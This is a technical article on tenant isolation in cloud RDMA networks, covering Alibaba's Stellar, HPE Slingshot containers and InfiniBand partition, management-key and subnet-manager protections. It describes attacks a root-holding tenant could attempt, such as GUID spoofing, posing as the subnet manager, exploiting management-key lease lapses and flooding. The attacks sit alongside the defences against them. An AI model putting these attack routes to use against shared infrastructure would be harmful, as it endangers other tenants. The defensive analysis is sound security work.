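A connection's set-up commands pass over virtio to the host, as in HyV. *JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the host's kernel driver decides whether the queue pair may be established but doesn't inspect later packets. The decision continues to limit the tenant because a connected queue pair stores its destination, and the tenant needs another set-up command to change it.

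The data path resembles HyV's. The program rings the card's doorbell directly, and the card reads and writes the registered buffers, so the translation from virtual to physical addresses must be in place by the time registration finishes.

When a rule changes, open connections that it now forbids keep working until the host finds them and either destroys their queue pairs or puts them into an error state. A packet filter, by contrast, applies the new rule to the next packet. An isolation guarantee for this kind of design should therefore state how soon the host closes forbidden connections, as well as whether it refuses new ones.

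Data transfer performs almost as well as on bare metal, according to He and colleagues, but GPU memory is an exception. In a comparison by Lu and colleagues, the approach used by HyV and MasQ wrote to GPU memory at only 141 gigabits per second, against 393 for Alibaba's newer system. HyV and MasQ were not optimised for GPUDirect RDMA, and their traffic took the longer route through the processor's root complex.

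### Stellar: the same split, adapted to GPUs

Alibaba's Stellar adapts the approach of HyV and MasQ to GPU servers. The company adopted it because VFs were inflexible and slow to start, and only a limited number could use GPUDirect. Lu and colleagues reported in 2025 that Stellar had run for over a year in Alibaba's serverless AI platform, on a 400-gigabit card built around a reprogrammable chip.

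Each container receives two virtio devices. One carries ordinary traffic such as TCP and performs about 5% worse than a VF would. Alibaba accepts the loss because TCP mostly carries control messages in AI workloads. The other device handles RDMA. Its driver sends the host every command that registers memory or creates, queries or modifies a queue pair. A driver on the host applies the security checks and operates the card. The container then rings its own doorbell directly.

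The virtual devices don't need PCIe numbers of their own, so the limit on how many PCIe functions can use GPUDirect no longer applies. Stellar supports up to 64,000 virtual devices and can create one in 1.5 seconds, about as fast as MasQ.

The tenant's address becomes a real one in an extended translation table on the card. Each entry also records whether the buffer is in main memory or GPU memory. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the table has two entries:

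| Memory key | Tenant's address | Address the card sends | Memory | How the request travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0x20000 | 0xB0000 | GPU | Marked as translated; the PCIe switch delivers it straight to the GPU |
| 0 | 0x1000 | 0xA000 | Main memory | Not marked; it goes to the root complex, where the IOMMU completes the translation |

The card's table is orders of magnitude larger than the address cache that a card with ATS relies on. In the test where a card with ATS slowed down once its cache overflowed, Stellar's throughput stayed constant.

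Stellar also avoids pinning all of a container's memory at the start. When a device is about to access a region for the first time, Stellar intercepts the operation, pins the surrounding block of 2 mebibytes (MiB) and enters it in the IOMMU. It records the block in a cache so that later operations can proceed at once. The benefit grows with the size of the container:

| Container memory | Start-up with the HyV and MasQ approach | Start-up with Stellar |
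|---|---|---|
| 32 GiB | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 160 GiB | 37 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1.6 TiB | 305 seconds | 20 seconds |

The GPU probably explains the apparent conflict between these figures and the small amount of memory that HyV pinned in its own test. That test measured only the network card, while Alibaba's containers also have GPUs, which access the container's memory directly. Lu and colleagues state that the older designs had to pin all the memory for both devices to work correctly.

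With Stellar's virtual device, latency and throughput in secure containers were nearly identical to bare metal. By comparison, a VF on an NVIDIA ConnectX-7 card, with packets wrapped for a virtual network (VXLAN), added 7% latency for 8-byte packets and lost 9% of bandwidth for 8-megabyte messages. Training on 256 GPUs ran at nearly the same speed in secure and ordinary containers. Stellar's best reported result, training up to 14% faster than on the ConnectX-7, comes from spreading packets over 128 network paths, not from its method of isolation.

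Lu and colleagues don't describe what happens to open connections when a security rule changes. The change would not affect those connections automatically, but the host could close them, as it could in MasQ, because it handles every command that modifies a queue pair.

### A doorbell left in the IOMMU

On-demand pinning introduced a fault that sent a GPU's memory accesses to the network card. The cause was a mismatch between two sets of page tables. The processor's tables translate addresses for programs in the container, and the IOMMU's tables translate them for devices such as the GPU. Stellar mapped doorbells in pages of 4 kibibytes (KiB) but registered memory with the IOMMU in 2-MiB blocks. The fault developed as follows:

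1. An RDMA program starts, and the driver maps the network card's doorbell to an address in the container. The entry goes into the processor's tables.
2. The GPU's driver allocates a command queue, the memory from which the GPU reads its instructions. By chance, the queue is next to the doorbell.
3. The GPU prepares to read the queue, so Stellar registers the surrounding 2-MiB block with the IOMMU. The block includes the doorbell.
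4. The RDMA program ends, and the doorbell disappears from the processor's tables. The GPU is still using its command queue, so the whole block stays in the IOMMU.
5. The container's operating system reuses the doorbell's old address for a second command queue. Stellar finds that the block is already registered and leaves the entry unchanged.

The processor and the GPU now use the same address for different things. The processor writes commands into main memory, but when the GPU tries to read them, the IOMMU redirects the read to the doorbell register. The GPU receives invalid commands, and the system has unrecoverable errors.

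Alibaba's engineers moved the doorbells into a separate address range that virtio provides for device memory. On-demand pinning covers only ordinary memory, so it can no longer include a doorbell by accident. Enlarging each doorbell to 2 MiB would have used more resources for every virtual device, and reducing the pinning blocks to 4 KiB would have required many more IOMMU updates.

The fix created a problem for GPUDirect Async, which lets the GPU start network transfers itself and so requires the GPU to have access to the doorbell. Alibaba changed the hypervisor to add the doorbell to the GPU's IOMMU tables when a program needs it.

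Lu and colleagues report this as a reliability problem inside one container, but such a stale mapping could also weaken isolation. If the host gave the old doorbell to another tenant while the mapping remained, the first tenant's GPU could still reach that doorbell. With GPUDirect Async, the hypervisor adds such mappings on purpose, so it must remove them before reusing the doorbell.

### Container networks on HPE Slingshot

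Slingshot, HPE's supercomputer network, divides set-up from transfer in the same way. A program asks the kernel driver for an endpoint, roughly equivalent to a queue pair, and then communicates with the card directly. Numbered virtual networks separate the traffic. The switches can enforce this separation by forwarding a packet only if both the sending and receiving cards have access to its virtual network.

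The driver controls which networks each program on a server may use. It normally checks the program's Linux user or group ID, which doesn't work for containers. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user with root inside a container can switch to any user ID there and so impersonate any user. Looking up the real ID on the host wouldn't help under Kubernetes, which many clouds use to schedule containers, because it runs all containers as one Linux user.

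Friese and colleagues extended the driver to check the container's network namespace instead. The kernel assigns the namespace's number, and programs in the container cannot change it. When a job requests Slingshot access, a service in the cluster reserves a virtual network for it. As each of the job's containers starts, a plugin registers the container's namespace with the driver as allowed to use that network. If no network is available, the container doesn't start. Several jobs can also share one network by claiming it together.

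The driver checks permission only when a program creates an endpoint, so withdrawing permission later does not close an endpoint that is already open. If the service immediately gave the same number to another customer, a process left over from the old job could be on the new customer's network. The service therefore waits 30 seconds before reusing a number, and the plugin makes sure that Kubernetes terminates any remaining containers of the old job within that time.

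Friese and colleagues report minimal overhead. Unlike HyV and MasQ, this design has the switches check every packet. The switches grant access to a card rather than to a container, so isolation between two containers that share a card depends on the driver and the card.

### What a tenant can still do to the card

In Stellar, a tenant cannot send set-up commands to the card without the host's approval. For those commands, Lu and colleagues' claim that Stellar keeps RDMA's performance "without compromising security" holds. But the tenant can still cause harm in several ways once the data path is direct.

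All of Stellar's virtual devices share one PCIe number, so the IOMMU cannot distinguish one tenant's requests from another's. Stellar instead gives each virtual machine separate registers and its own protection domain, which the card enforces. An error in the card's table or in the domain check could therefore expose another tenant's memory, whereas with VFs the IOMMU would block many of the bad accesses that errors in the table cause. The host's driver also becomes a target, because it processes commands that a hostile tenant could write.

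The tenant fills the queue itself and no host software checks the entries, so the card must handle malformed ones safely. The card must also cope with a tenant that rings the doorbell as fast as it can. The host can set quotas on set-up commands, as Wang and colleagues do for containers, but these quotas do not limit the rate of requests on an approved queue pair. HyV leaves rate limits to the card's settings.

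A rule checked at set-up allows or forbids a whole connection. Once a connection is approved, the tenant can attempt any operation on it, including guessing memory keys, and only the remote card can refuse. Chen and colleagues describe an operator who wants to let a client read a server's memory but not write to it. Conventional network rules based on addresses and ports cannot distinguish reads from writes, and RDMA's own access rights can do so only if the server registers its memory correctly.

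Chen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can pass the check at set-up and then forge packet headers to hijack someone else's connection. An ordinary queue pair doesn't make this easy, because the card writes the headers. The attacker needs another way to send packets, such as the flaw reported in *NeVerMore*. A tenant's ordinary network device may also offer one, since RoCE packets are UDP packets and a tenant with root can construct them by hand. The provider has to filter or contain that traffic separately.

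To close these gaps in the network path, Chen and colleagues check every RDMA packet on a DPU, a network card with its own processors. Their rules can match on queue pair and operation type. The DPU also checks traffic between two tenants on the same server, which a switch rule would not cover. On a 200-gigabit network, the prototype ran at line rate with a 99th-percentile latency of 4.33 microseconds, and reached up to 8.63 times FreeFlow's throughput. Chen and colleagues assume that the tenant cannot take over the DPU.

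Checking each packet is most useful for a storage server that several customers share. In a training cluster, the host can refuse every connection between tenants when it is set up, and that rule rarely needs to change while a job is running. On bare metal, no host-based design can restrain the customer, who has root access to the host software that would do the checking.

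## InfiniBand partitions: assignment, matching and enforcement

On a bare-metal server the customer controls the operating system, so the check that separates tenants has to run where the customer cannot change it. InfiniBand runs it in the network card and the switch. Every data packet carries a partition key (P_Key), a 16-bit number that identifies a group of ports, and the hardware drops any packet whose key does not match. The hardware checks every packet, not only when a connection is set up, so removing a server from a partition also cuts off its open connections.

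### The P_Key and the matching rule

The lower 15 bits of a P_Key are the partition's number. The top bit is 1 for full membership and 0 for limited membership. A full member of partition 0x0101 has the P_Key 0x8101, and a limited member has 0x0101. Zero is not a valid partition number, and 0x7fff is reserved for the default partition, which leaves 32,766 numbers for tenants.

Two P_Keys match if both of these conditions hold:

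- Their lower 15 bits are equal.
- At least one of them has the top bit set.

Limited members of a partition can thus exchange packets with full members but not with each other.

Each queue pair uses one P_Key from its port's table, and the card puts that P_Key on every packet the queue pair sends. According to RDMAmojo's *Partition Key (P_Key)* (2014), the receiving card compares the packet's P_Key with the receiving queue pair's. If they don't match, the card silently drops the packet and, on models that support it, increments a counter. The queue pair's state does not change, so an outsider cannot break a connection just by sending packets with the wrong P_Key.

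### Two tenants and the default partition

Suppose tenant A rents servers A1 and A2, and tenant B rents B1 and B2. The provider gives A partition 0x0101 and B partition 0x0102. All four servers also belong to the default partition, because the subnet manager and other management services use it to communicate with them. In the configuration format of OpenSM, the subnet manager in NVIDIA's fabric management software, the set-up looks like this, with names in place of the ports' GUIDs:

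```
Default=0x7fff : ALL=limited, SELF=full ;
TenantA=0x0101, defmember=full : A1, A2 ;
TenantB=0x0102, defmember=full : B1, B2 ;
```

"SELF" is the subnet manager's own port. A1's table now contains 0x8101 and 0x7fff, and B1's contains 0x8102 and 0x7fff. A packet from B1 to A1 can carry either of B1's P_Keys, but A1's card drops it in both cases. The lower bits of 0x8102 match nothing in A1's table. The lower bits of 0x7fff match A1's default entry, but neither side is a full member. The subnet manager uses 0xffff, the full-member form of the default P_Key, so it can reach every port.

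Now suppose the provider changes the first line to `Default=0x7fff : ALL=full ;`. Every server then has 0xffff in its table, and any two servers match:

| Pair | Tenants are limited members of the default partition | Tenants are full members of the default partition |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Can communicate through 0x0101 | Can communicate through 0x0101 or the default partition |
| B1 and B2 | Can communicate through 0x0102 | Can communicate through 0x0102 or the default partition |
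| Any server of A and any server of B | Cannot communicate | Can communicate through the default partition |
| Any server and the subnet manager | Can communicate through the default partition | Can communicate through the default partition |

Even if only B1 becomes a full member of the default partition by mistake, it can exchange packets with every other tenant's server, because the rule requires only one full member in each pair.

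The tenant partitions still exist after the change and still protect some traffic. For example, a queue pair on A1 that uses 0x8101 continues to reject B1's packets. Only queue pairs that use the default partition are exposed, but a program can easily create one by accident. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Network*, part of the manual for its Windows driver, explains that the default P_Key is first in the table unless an administrator changes this, and that the driver sends IP traffic with whichever P_Key is first. Full membership makes accidental use of the default partition harder to notice, because two servers that rely on the default entry can connect even if they belong to different tenants, whereas with limited membership the connection would fail.

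By default, NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) makes every card port a full member of the default partition, according to NVIDIA's *Partitioning*. However, the security advice in NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* is to make all end nodes limited members and give each tenant its own P_Key. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* also requires `default_membership = limited` at sites with several tenants.

OpenSM by itself behaves differently. If a partition file exists but has no rule for the default partition, ordinary ports become limited members of that partition. If the file is missing or OpenSM cannot read it, they all become full members, so losing the file lets every port communicate with every other through the default partition. For ports listed in an ordinary partition, OpenSM assumes limited membership. An administrator who forgets the word "full" there stops a tenant's own servers from communicating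 with each other but does not weaken isolation between tenants.

Oracle's Exadata database machine can run several database clusters in virtual machines on one system. According to Oracle's documentation, all of these virtual machines use the partition key 0xffff unless the administrator sets up custom partitions. Oracle's remedy is to give each database cluster one partition for internal traffic and another for reaching storage.

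### From a customer's order to a programmed switch

Oracle's rented GPU clusters show how a P_Key gets from an order to the hardware. Oracle describes the following process:

1. A customer creates a compute cluster, and Oracle's control plane, the software that manages its cloud, allocates a unique P_Key to it.
2. The control plane assigns a bare-metal server to the cluster. It sends the GUIDs of the server's network cards to the subnet manager and associates them with the cluster's P_Key.
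3. The subnet manager writes the P_Key into the tables of those cards and of the switches they connect to. The server is now a full member of the customer's partition and a limited member of the default one.
4. When the customer gives up the server, the control plane removes its GUIDs from the partition, and the subnet manager updates the hardware.

The control plane also periodically compares its records with the subnet manager's configuration. The customer's only role in these steps is to order and release servers. Because a tenant with root access can change a card's GUID, Oracle also checks where in the fabric each GUID appears.

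Oracle does not say how often it makes this comparison. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* gives more detail for NVIDIA Infra Controller, software that providers can use to assign servers to tenants. The provider sets aside ranges of P_Keys, and the controller assigns a free one from these ranges when a tenant creates a partition. Every 60 seconds by default, a monitoring process reads the actual memberships from UFM and compares them with those the tenants' configurations require. It adds missing GUIDs and removes those that no longer belong. After a change, it checks again about a second later. A new server is not ready for its tenant until its actual and required memberships match.

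A released server may therefore stay in its old partition for up to a minute, or longer if UFM is unreachable. A customer who received the server during that time would be inside the previous customer's network. To prevent this, the controller marks the server as awaiting clean-up and does not reassign it until UFM confirms that every GUID is gone from the old partition.

The same process corrects some manual mistakes. If an administrator adds a server to the wrong tenant's partition in UFM, the error normally lasts until the next pass. The monitor does not clean up partitions outside its assigned ranges. If it finds full membership of the default partition, it raises a security alert but does not correct it.

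### Why the switch has to check as well

The subnet manager is not in the path of ordinary traffic. The cards and switches enforce partitions using the tables it has given them.

According to Oracle, the card's firmware limits the host to the partitions that the subnet manager has configured. The card's signature check stops a tenant with root access from replacing that firmware, but a flaw in the firmware could still let the tenant bypass the limit.

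The receiving card can check the P_Key in a packet, but not whether the sender was assigned that key. If B1 found a way to send packets marked 0x8101, A1's card would accept them as tenant A's. The switch next to B1 prevents this because it holds the list of P_Keys that the subnet manager assigned to B1's port. Since 0x8101 is not on that list, the switch drops the packets.

Membership bits raise the same problem. B1 is a limited member of the default partition, so its packets there should carry 0x7fff. If it could send 0xffff instead, every other server would treat it as a full member. Oracle says its switches refuse any packet that deviates from the entries programmed for the port, which would block B1's 0xffff packets as long as the switch compares all 16 bits.

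Oracle's switches check packets when they arrive from a server and again when they leave the switch. A mismatch triggers a message to the subnet manager and an alert to Oracle's staff.

The switch's check also stops unwanted packets from taking up network bandwidth. *Security Enhancement in InfiniBand Architecture* (Lee, Kim and Yousif, 2005) pointed out that the InfiniBand specification required partition checks in network cards but left them optional in switches. Without switch checks, a tenant can flood the fabric with packets that carry random P_Keys. The receiving cards drop every one, but only after the packets have crossed the network and delayed other traffic.

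Lee and Kim, in *A Comprehensive Framework for Enhancing Security in InfiniBand Architecture*, simulated this attack in 2007 on 16 machines divided into four partitions. As they added attackers, average latency rose about sixfold for high-priority traffic and eighteenfold for ordinary traffic. The simulated links ran at 2.5 gigabits per second, so the increases don't predict the effect on a modern cluster, but the mechanism doesn't depend on link speed.

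Filtering at edge switches requires little memory. Lee and colleagues calculated that a switch next to a server needs only that server's P_Keys, whereas checking at every switch would require each one to store the P_Keys of all servers. If every edge switch filters, no invalid packets reach the switches in the middle. Lee and colleagues also proposed reducing the work further by turning on the filter only after a receiver reported a violation. That would let the first packets of an attack through, which makes it a poor choice when tenants are strangers to each other.

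OpenSM can configure switches to check P_Keys on incoming packets, outgoing packets, both or neither, and the default is both. So even if a provider says it separates tenants with P_Keys, its switches may not enforce them.

Switch checks are also weaker when tenants share a network card, because the switch port must admit the P_Keys of every tenant on the card. If one tenant could make the card use a neighbour's P_Key, the switch would let the packet through.

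### Subnet management packets are exempt

Partition checks don't apply to subnet management packets, which the subnet manager uses to discover and configure the fabric. O'Reilly's *The SMI and Partitions* explains that the interface that handles these packets counts as a member of all partitions. The receiver does not check the packets' P_Key, and the sender may set it to any value, though the convention is 0xffff.

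The exemption lets the subnet manager configure a port that does not yet have a valid table. It also means that partitions cannot stop a tenant from sending configuration commands to a neighbour's card or to a switch, even if the tenant is only a limited member of the default partition or is removed from it. The provider needs to use management keys and block these commands at the tenant's card.

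Other management traffic, such as route lookup requests, does go through the partition check, which is why servers need their limited membership of the default partition.

### NVIDIA's claim of cryptographic separation

In 2026 NVIDIA introduced security profiles that configure a multi-tenant InfiniBand network with one click. According to its announcement, the profile for bare-metal clouds leaves tenants "cryptographically and logically separated at the hardware level", but the explanation before this claim describes only ordinary P_Keys.

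Other NVIDIA documents contradict the word "cryptographically". *Security in InfiniBand*, the main text of the company's security guidelines, states that InfiniBand keys "are not involved in cryptographic operations" and serve as access tokens. *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, an earlier post on the same subject, says that the keys don't encrypt data and that this avoids slowing the network. But the post is inconsistent, because its closing paragraph mentions "encrypted key exchanges" that it doesn't describe earlier.

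The announcement mentions random seeds for management keys, which the writer may have had in mind. But these belong to a different, more secure profile, and they make the keys harder to guess without encrypting anything. A newer InfiniBand standard does not explain the wording either. The InfiniBand Trade Association's *What's new* (2025) lists the additions in Release 2.0 of the specification, which include a security architecture and key management for network probes (packets that measure the state of the network), but no encryption of tenants' traffic.

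The announcement's term "logically separated" is accurate, but "cryptographically" is not. A customer who believed the announcement and was deciding whether to encrypt data before sending it between servers could reasonably conclude that the network already did so.

### What a plain number can guarantee

A P_Key does not have to be secret. There are so few possible values that an attacker could try them all, and anyone who sees a packet can read its P_Key. But knowing tenant A's number doesn't help tenant B as long as B's card and switch refuse to send it. The guarantee comes from hardware that tenants don't control, and it holds if four conditions are met:

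- The provider has assigned the right P_Keys and made tenants limited members of the default partition.
- Each GUID in the assignment belongs to the server that the provider thinks it does.
- Tenants cannot rewrite the tables or impersonate the subnet manager.
- The switches check P_Keys and work correctly.

Under these conditions, ordinary packets from one tenant don't reach another tenant's servers, so encryption would add little protection against a tenant attacking from a rented server.

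The P_Key offers no protection against someone who can read or alter packets inside the network. Lee and Kim point out that a compromised switch could copy everything passing through it, because InfiniBand has no encryption. The attacker would also learn the plaintext keys in those packets and could use them in forged ones. InfiniBand packets carry checksums to detect transmission errors, but these involve no secret, so a forger can calculate them too. Customers who trust the provider and its equipment may accept this risk, but P_Keys are not enough for those who want protection from the provider's staff or from an intruder in its switches.

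A cryptographic partition would need a secret as well as a number. Lee and Kim proposed giving each partition a secret key, which its network cards would use to encrypt and authenticate every packet. An attacker who copied the P_Key could not produce a valid packet without the secret. In simulations, the scheme added 12.4% to latency for 64-byte packets and 0.7% for 1,024-byte packets. An earlier design by Lee and colleagues authenticated packets without encrypting them. It kept the packet format by replacing an existing 32-bit checksum with an authentication code, and the chance of forgery was as low as about one in a billion. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues later designed sRDMA, which encrypts and authenticates RDMA traffic on programmable network cards.

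Encryption might not protect tenants from a configuration mistake. In Lee and Kim's design, the subnet manager distributes secret keys along with the P_Keys. If it placed tenant B's server in tenant A's partition, it would also give B the secret key. Tenant A's data would then stay unreadable only if A had created the encryption keys itself and kept them from the provider's management system.

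## Protecting the InfiniBand management layer from a tenant with root

Partitions keep tenants apart only if the provider alone can change them. The subnet manager (SM), which sets them, is exposed because it has to exchange packets with the tenants' cards over a shared network. On Ethernet, a provider can require a server to authenticate before it joins the back-end network, but InfiniBand has no such step, according to Oracle. A bare-metal customer can also try to send management packets.

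These packets, called management datagrams (MADs), come in two kinds:

- Subnet management packets (SMPs), which are exempt from partition checks, travel between the devices' queue pairs numbered 0.
- General management packets, which are not exempt, go to queue pair 1. They do everything else, such as looking up routes and reading error counters.

A hostile tenant could use this traffic to claim a false identity, pose as the SM, ask about other customers or flood the SM with requests. Each threat has its own defence, and some defences depend on others.

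### A card that reports a false GUID

A card's GUID determines its partitions. According to NVIDIA's security guidelines, the subnet manager (SM) reads the GUID from the card, which stores it in flash memory. Oracle found that a tenant with root can change the GUID, so the SM may read a false one.

If a tenant copies the GUID of another customer's card while that card is on the network, the SM detects the duplicate and disables both cards, so the innocent customer loses a connection. Oracle calls this the best case but does not describe a worse one. One possibility is that the genuine card is offline, in which case the SM would have no duplicate to detect and could put the attacker's card in the other customer's partition.

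NVIDIA's publications disagree about how serious GUID spoofing is. A company blog post describes GUIDs as hard-coded, "making spoofing nearly impossible", yet it also recommends a defence against spoofed devices. The guidelines, which NVIDIA last updated in May 2025, warn that a false GUID can harm the availability of the genuine card. Oracle's finding supports the guidelines. Spoofing may be nearly impossible for a user without administrative rights, but it is not for a bare-metal customer. An older manual for NVIDIA's ConnectX-3 cards describes a feature that stops untrusted hosts from changing a card's main GUID, so the company has known about the problem for a long time.

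A compromised card can also misreport its type. If it poses as a switch, the SM gets a false picture of the network.

The defence is a static topology file, which tells the SM what to expect at the end of every cable. Each line gives a switch, a port on it, the GUID and port number of the neighbour, the neighbour's type and the intended state of the link. With names in place of GUIDs, two lines might read:

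```
Switch1, 26, CardA, 1, HCA, Active
Switch1, 29, CardB, 1, HCA, Active
```

Suppose the tenant on port 29 changes CardB's GUID to CardA's. The SM then finds two cards with the same GUID and needs the file to determine which is genuine. The file lists CardB on port 29, so the SM disables that port and leaves port 26 alone. The SM repeats the comparison each time it sweeps the network for changes. If it finds a device that isn't in the file, it alerts the management software and either ignores or isolates the device, depending on a setting.

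The file is only as reliable as the source of its GUIDs. NVIDIA's runbook for multi-tenant sites shows how to generate a first version by scanning the running network. If a tenant had already changed a GUID, the scan would record the false one as correct. The runbook's sample file also sets every neighbour's type to "Any", which would let a card identify itself as a switch.

For its GB200 clusters, Oracle avoids the first problem by recording the GUIDs of all cards and switches while its manufacturing teams test the racks at the factory. The GUIDs go into an inventory system, and Oracle's control plane combines them with the planned wiring to produce a file that covers every link.

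The provider must also update the file whenever it replaces a card or moves a cable, or the SM will shut out legitimate equipment. Oracle has automated this work, from first installation to the replacement of faulty parts. The file describes physical links, so a provider that divides a card among tenants also needs the record of which virtual GUIDs belong to which card.

### A tenant who poses as the subnet manager

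A tenant could try to act as the subnet manager (SM) by sending configuration commands straight to a switch or another customer's card, or by running their own SM and trying to take over from the provider's.

#### The management key

The main defence against direct commands is the management key (M_Key), a 64-bit number that the SM stores on each device. The device drops any configuration command without the right key and can report the attempt to the SM.

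How well the key protects a port depends on a setting called the protection level, which NVIDIA defines as follows:

| Level | Reading a port's settings | Changing them | Can a stranger read the M_Key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No key needed | Key needed | Yes, the port includes it in its reply |
| 1 | No key needed | Key needed | No, the port returns zero instead |
| 2 or 3 | Key needed | Key needed | No |

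The hardware enforces InfiniBand's keys only at the level that the provider has chosen. At level 0, an attacker who can send SMPs can read the key and then use it. NVIDIA claims in a blog post that even root access on a compromised server can't override the keys, because the hardware enforces them, but that enforcement doesn't stop an attacker from using a key read at level 0.

NVIDIA recommends level 2. At that level, a provider must supply its diagnostic tools with the right keys, according to *Security Features*, a chapter of the manual for NVIDIA's UFM management software. At level 1, read-only tools can work without the keys.

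Many networks use one M_Key for all devices, so a leak from one device exposes all the others. NVIDIA's SM can instead calculate a separate key for each port from the port's GUID and a secret seed. GUIDs are not secret, so the seed has to be random. The manual describes a setting for this, but one of its examples for other management keys uses 1 as the seed. An administrator who copied that example would get keys that an outsider might be able to calculate.

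The manual also warns that some settings exist in both UFM's file and the SM's, and that UFM may overwrite the SM's copy when it starts. A provider that turns on separate M_Keys only in the SM's file may therefore lose them the next time UFM restarts.

Oracle sets a different key on every switch and card and replaces the keys daily. NVIDIA recommends the same interval and allows one as short as ten minutes. Rotation limits how long a stolen key remains useful, but the SM changes keys only on devices that can hold two at once. The SM also waits one full interval after starting before it first changes the keys, so a daily schedule would never take effect on an SM that restarted more often than once a day.

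#### When the key lapses

An M_Key could lock the provider out of its own network if the SM failed and its replacement did not know the key. InfiniBand therefore gives the key a lease period, which NVIDIA's SM sets to 60 seconds by default. The lease works like this:

1. A port receives a command with the wrong key. It drops the command, reports it to the SM and starts a timer.
2. If the SM answers before the time is up, the key stays in force.
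3. If no answer arrives, the key stops protecting the port, and another SM can take control of it.

The M_Key is therefore weakest when the SM is down. During an outage of more than a minute, an attacker could start the timer by sending a wrong key and find the port open when the timer ran out. An attacker could also cause this by flooding the SM until it stopped answering, so defending against rogue SMs includes protecting the legitimate SM from flooding.

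The InfiniBand specification allows an M_Key lease that never expires, which is set with a lease period of zero. But if a provider uses separate M_Keys, NVIDIA's subnet manager changes a period of zero back to 60 seconds.

#### Taking over from the real subnet manager

A network can have several subnet managers (SMs), with one in charge and the others on standby. When they discover each other, the one with the highest priority takes over, and a tie goes to the one with the lowest GUID. These rules help a provider recover from a failure, but a tenant who runs their own SM can choose its priority.

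NVIDIA describes two protections:

- The SM_Key is a secret number shared by the provider's SMs. They check it before one hands control to another.
- The allowed list contains the GUIDs of the ports that may run an SM. The active SM ignores takeover requests from any other.

A tenant with root can change a GUID, so the GUID list is not enough without the SM_Key and the static topology file. Oracle gives its own subnet manager the highest priority and requires a matching SM_Key for any handover.

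Standby SMs also need protection from mistakes. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* reports that if a GUID is on the allowed list, a recent version of UFM will not add it to a partition at the first position in the port's table. Such an entry could have given a standby SM full membership of the management partition.

#### Blocking the packets at the tenant's card

The SMP firewall stops a tenant's commands before they reach the network. The card's firmware takes sole control of queue pair 0, so software on the host can't send or receive SMPs. The provider's SM can still configure the card, because the firmware answers it. According to NVIDIA, the firmware on older cards gives the host's driver the information it needs, such as the SM's address.

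Oracle introduced the firewall to cover periods when the SM is absent and the M_Key might lapse. The firewall also prevents a customer's server from using SMPs to read information about other devices, whereas Oracle's account of its management keys mentions only write requests.

The firewall is a setting stored on the card, so a tenant with root could turn it off unless the provider locks the card. NVIDIA's *Secure Host* describes the lock. The provider sets a 64-bit key on the card, after which the host cannot install firmware or change stored settings without the key. Oracle locks the card before handing over a server. A provider that loses the key has to open the server, fit a jumper on the card, reboot and reinstall the firmware, which would be slow across thousands of cards.

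The lock also depends on the signature check that stops Oracle's tenants from replacing the firmware. According to NVIDIA's *secure firmware update*, the card itself verifies the signature and checks that the firmware is meant for its model. On older devices, the update tool did the checking and wrote directly to the card's flash memory, so the protection depended on software that a tenant with root controls. Newer cards with this feature disable the commands for writing to arbitrary locations in flash.

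The firewall must be on at every server that doesn't run an SM. If even one card lacks it, that card's tenant can send SMPs anywhere in the network, with only the M_Keys as a barrier. NVIDIA's practical guidelines list the firewall and the static topology file as "defense in depth", separately from the main steps. This ranking suits a company whose servers run only its own software. It suits bare metal less well, because only the file can be used to distinguish a false GUID from a real one, and only the firewall keeps working when the SM is down.

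### Keys for other management functions

The SMP firewall blocks only SMPs. General management packets can also change how a network behaves, so InfiniBand has further keys for them. NVIDIA's main ones are:

| Key | What it protects | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| VS_Key | NVIDIA's diagnostic and configuration tools | One per port |
| CC_Key | Congestion control settings | One per port |
| N2N_Key | Messages between devices about routing and failed links | One per link |
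| PM_Key | Traffic and error counters, including the ability to reset them | Not specified |
| AM_Key | The service that lets switches add up numbers from several servers | One for the network |

Correctly configured partitions already stop these packets from reaching another tenant's card, so the keys are a second barrier in case an administrator gets the partitions wrong.

Each key is enabled separately in the configuration, so turning on the M_Key does not turn on the others. The keys also have their own lease periods, so several can lapse in the same way during a long outage. NVIDIA's tool for periodic key updates changes only per-port keys, so it does not update the AM_Key.

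### Asking the network about other tenants

A server sometimes needs information from the management layer, such as the route to another server. It requests this from the subnet administrator (SA), a companion service to the SM. The SA's database covers the whole network, including routes, multicast groups, available services and the switches' forwarding tables. A tenant who could search it freely might discover how many servers other customers have and where they are, and one who could change it might disrupt those servers.

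The SA distinguishes requests by the SA_Key that they carry:

- A request with the right key counts as trusted.
- A request with zero in place of the key counts as untrusted. Tenants' ordinary requests fall into this group.
- The SA drops and reports a request with any other number.

Sensitive operations, which for Oracle include GUID lookups, require a trusted request. Oracle also changes the SA_Key periodically and alerts its security staff when a request arrives with the wrong key.

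The key alone leaves open what an untrusted request may do. NVIDIA's SM has a stricter mode, the enhanced trust model, that reduces this to a short list. According to the UFM manual, a tenant may then:

- look up the route between two ports, if the request names both
- join or leave multicast groups
- publish or remove an entry for a service
- subscribe to reports of events, other than security events
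- ask which functions the SA supports

A tenant can no longer request a table of all routes. In this mode the SA can also refuse proxy requests, in which one port requests a change that affects another. A separate check, on by default, drops any request whose two network addresses belong to different ports.

The enhanced trust model is off by default. The manual is also inconsistent about requests to set or delete a port's GUID records. According to one passage, the SA drops these requests from untrusted senders when a certain option is off, but according to another, it accepts them. The first version fits the option's name, but a provider would have to test it to be sure.

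Service entries need protection because a tenant could publish a false one. If the false entry were for the service that adds up numbers in the switches, for example, servers looking for that service might contact the tenant instead. A service key prevents this by making the SA reject changes to a named entry unless the sender knows its secret.

In this mode, the SA drops forbidden requests without replying. It logs only the 1st, 2nd, 5th, 10th, 20th and 50th attempts from the same sender, and so on at widening intervals. This stops an attacker from filling the log, but detecting a long series of probes depends on someone reading the few lines it leaves.

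### Flooding the subnet manager

The SM controls when it sends most of its configuration packets, so it can control the number of replies, but any server can send the SA a request at any time. The SMP firewall does not help against these requests because they are general management packets, which tenants have legitimate reasons to send.

Providers can limit the load on the SA by restricting how many requests per second it accepts from each port. They can also cap how many entries a port may register, which prevents a tenant from filling the SA's memory. NVIDIA's example configuration allows 128 multicast groups, 32 services and 32 event subscriptions per port.

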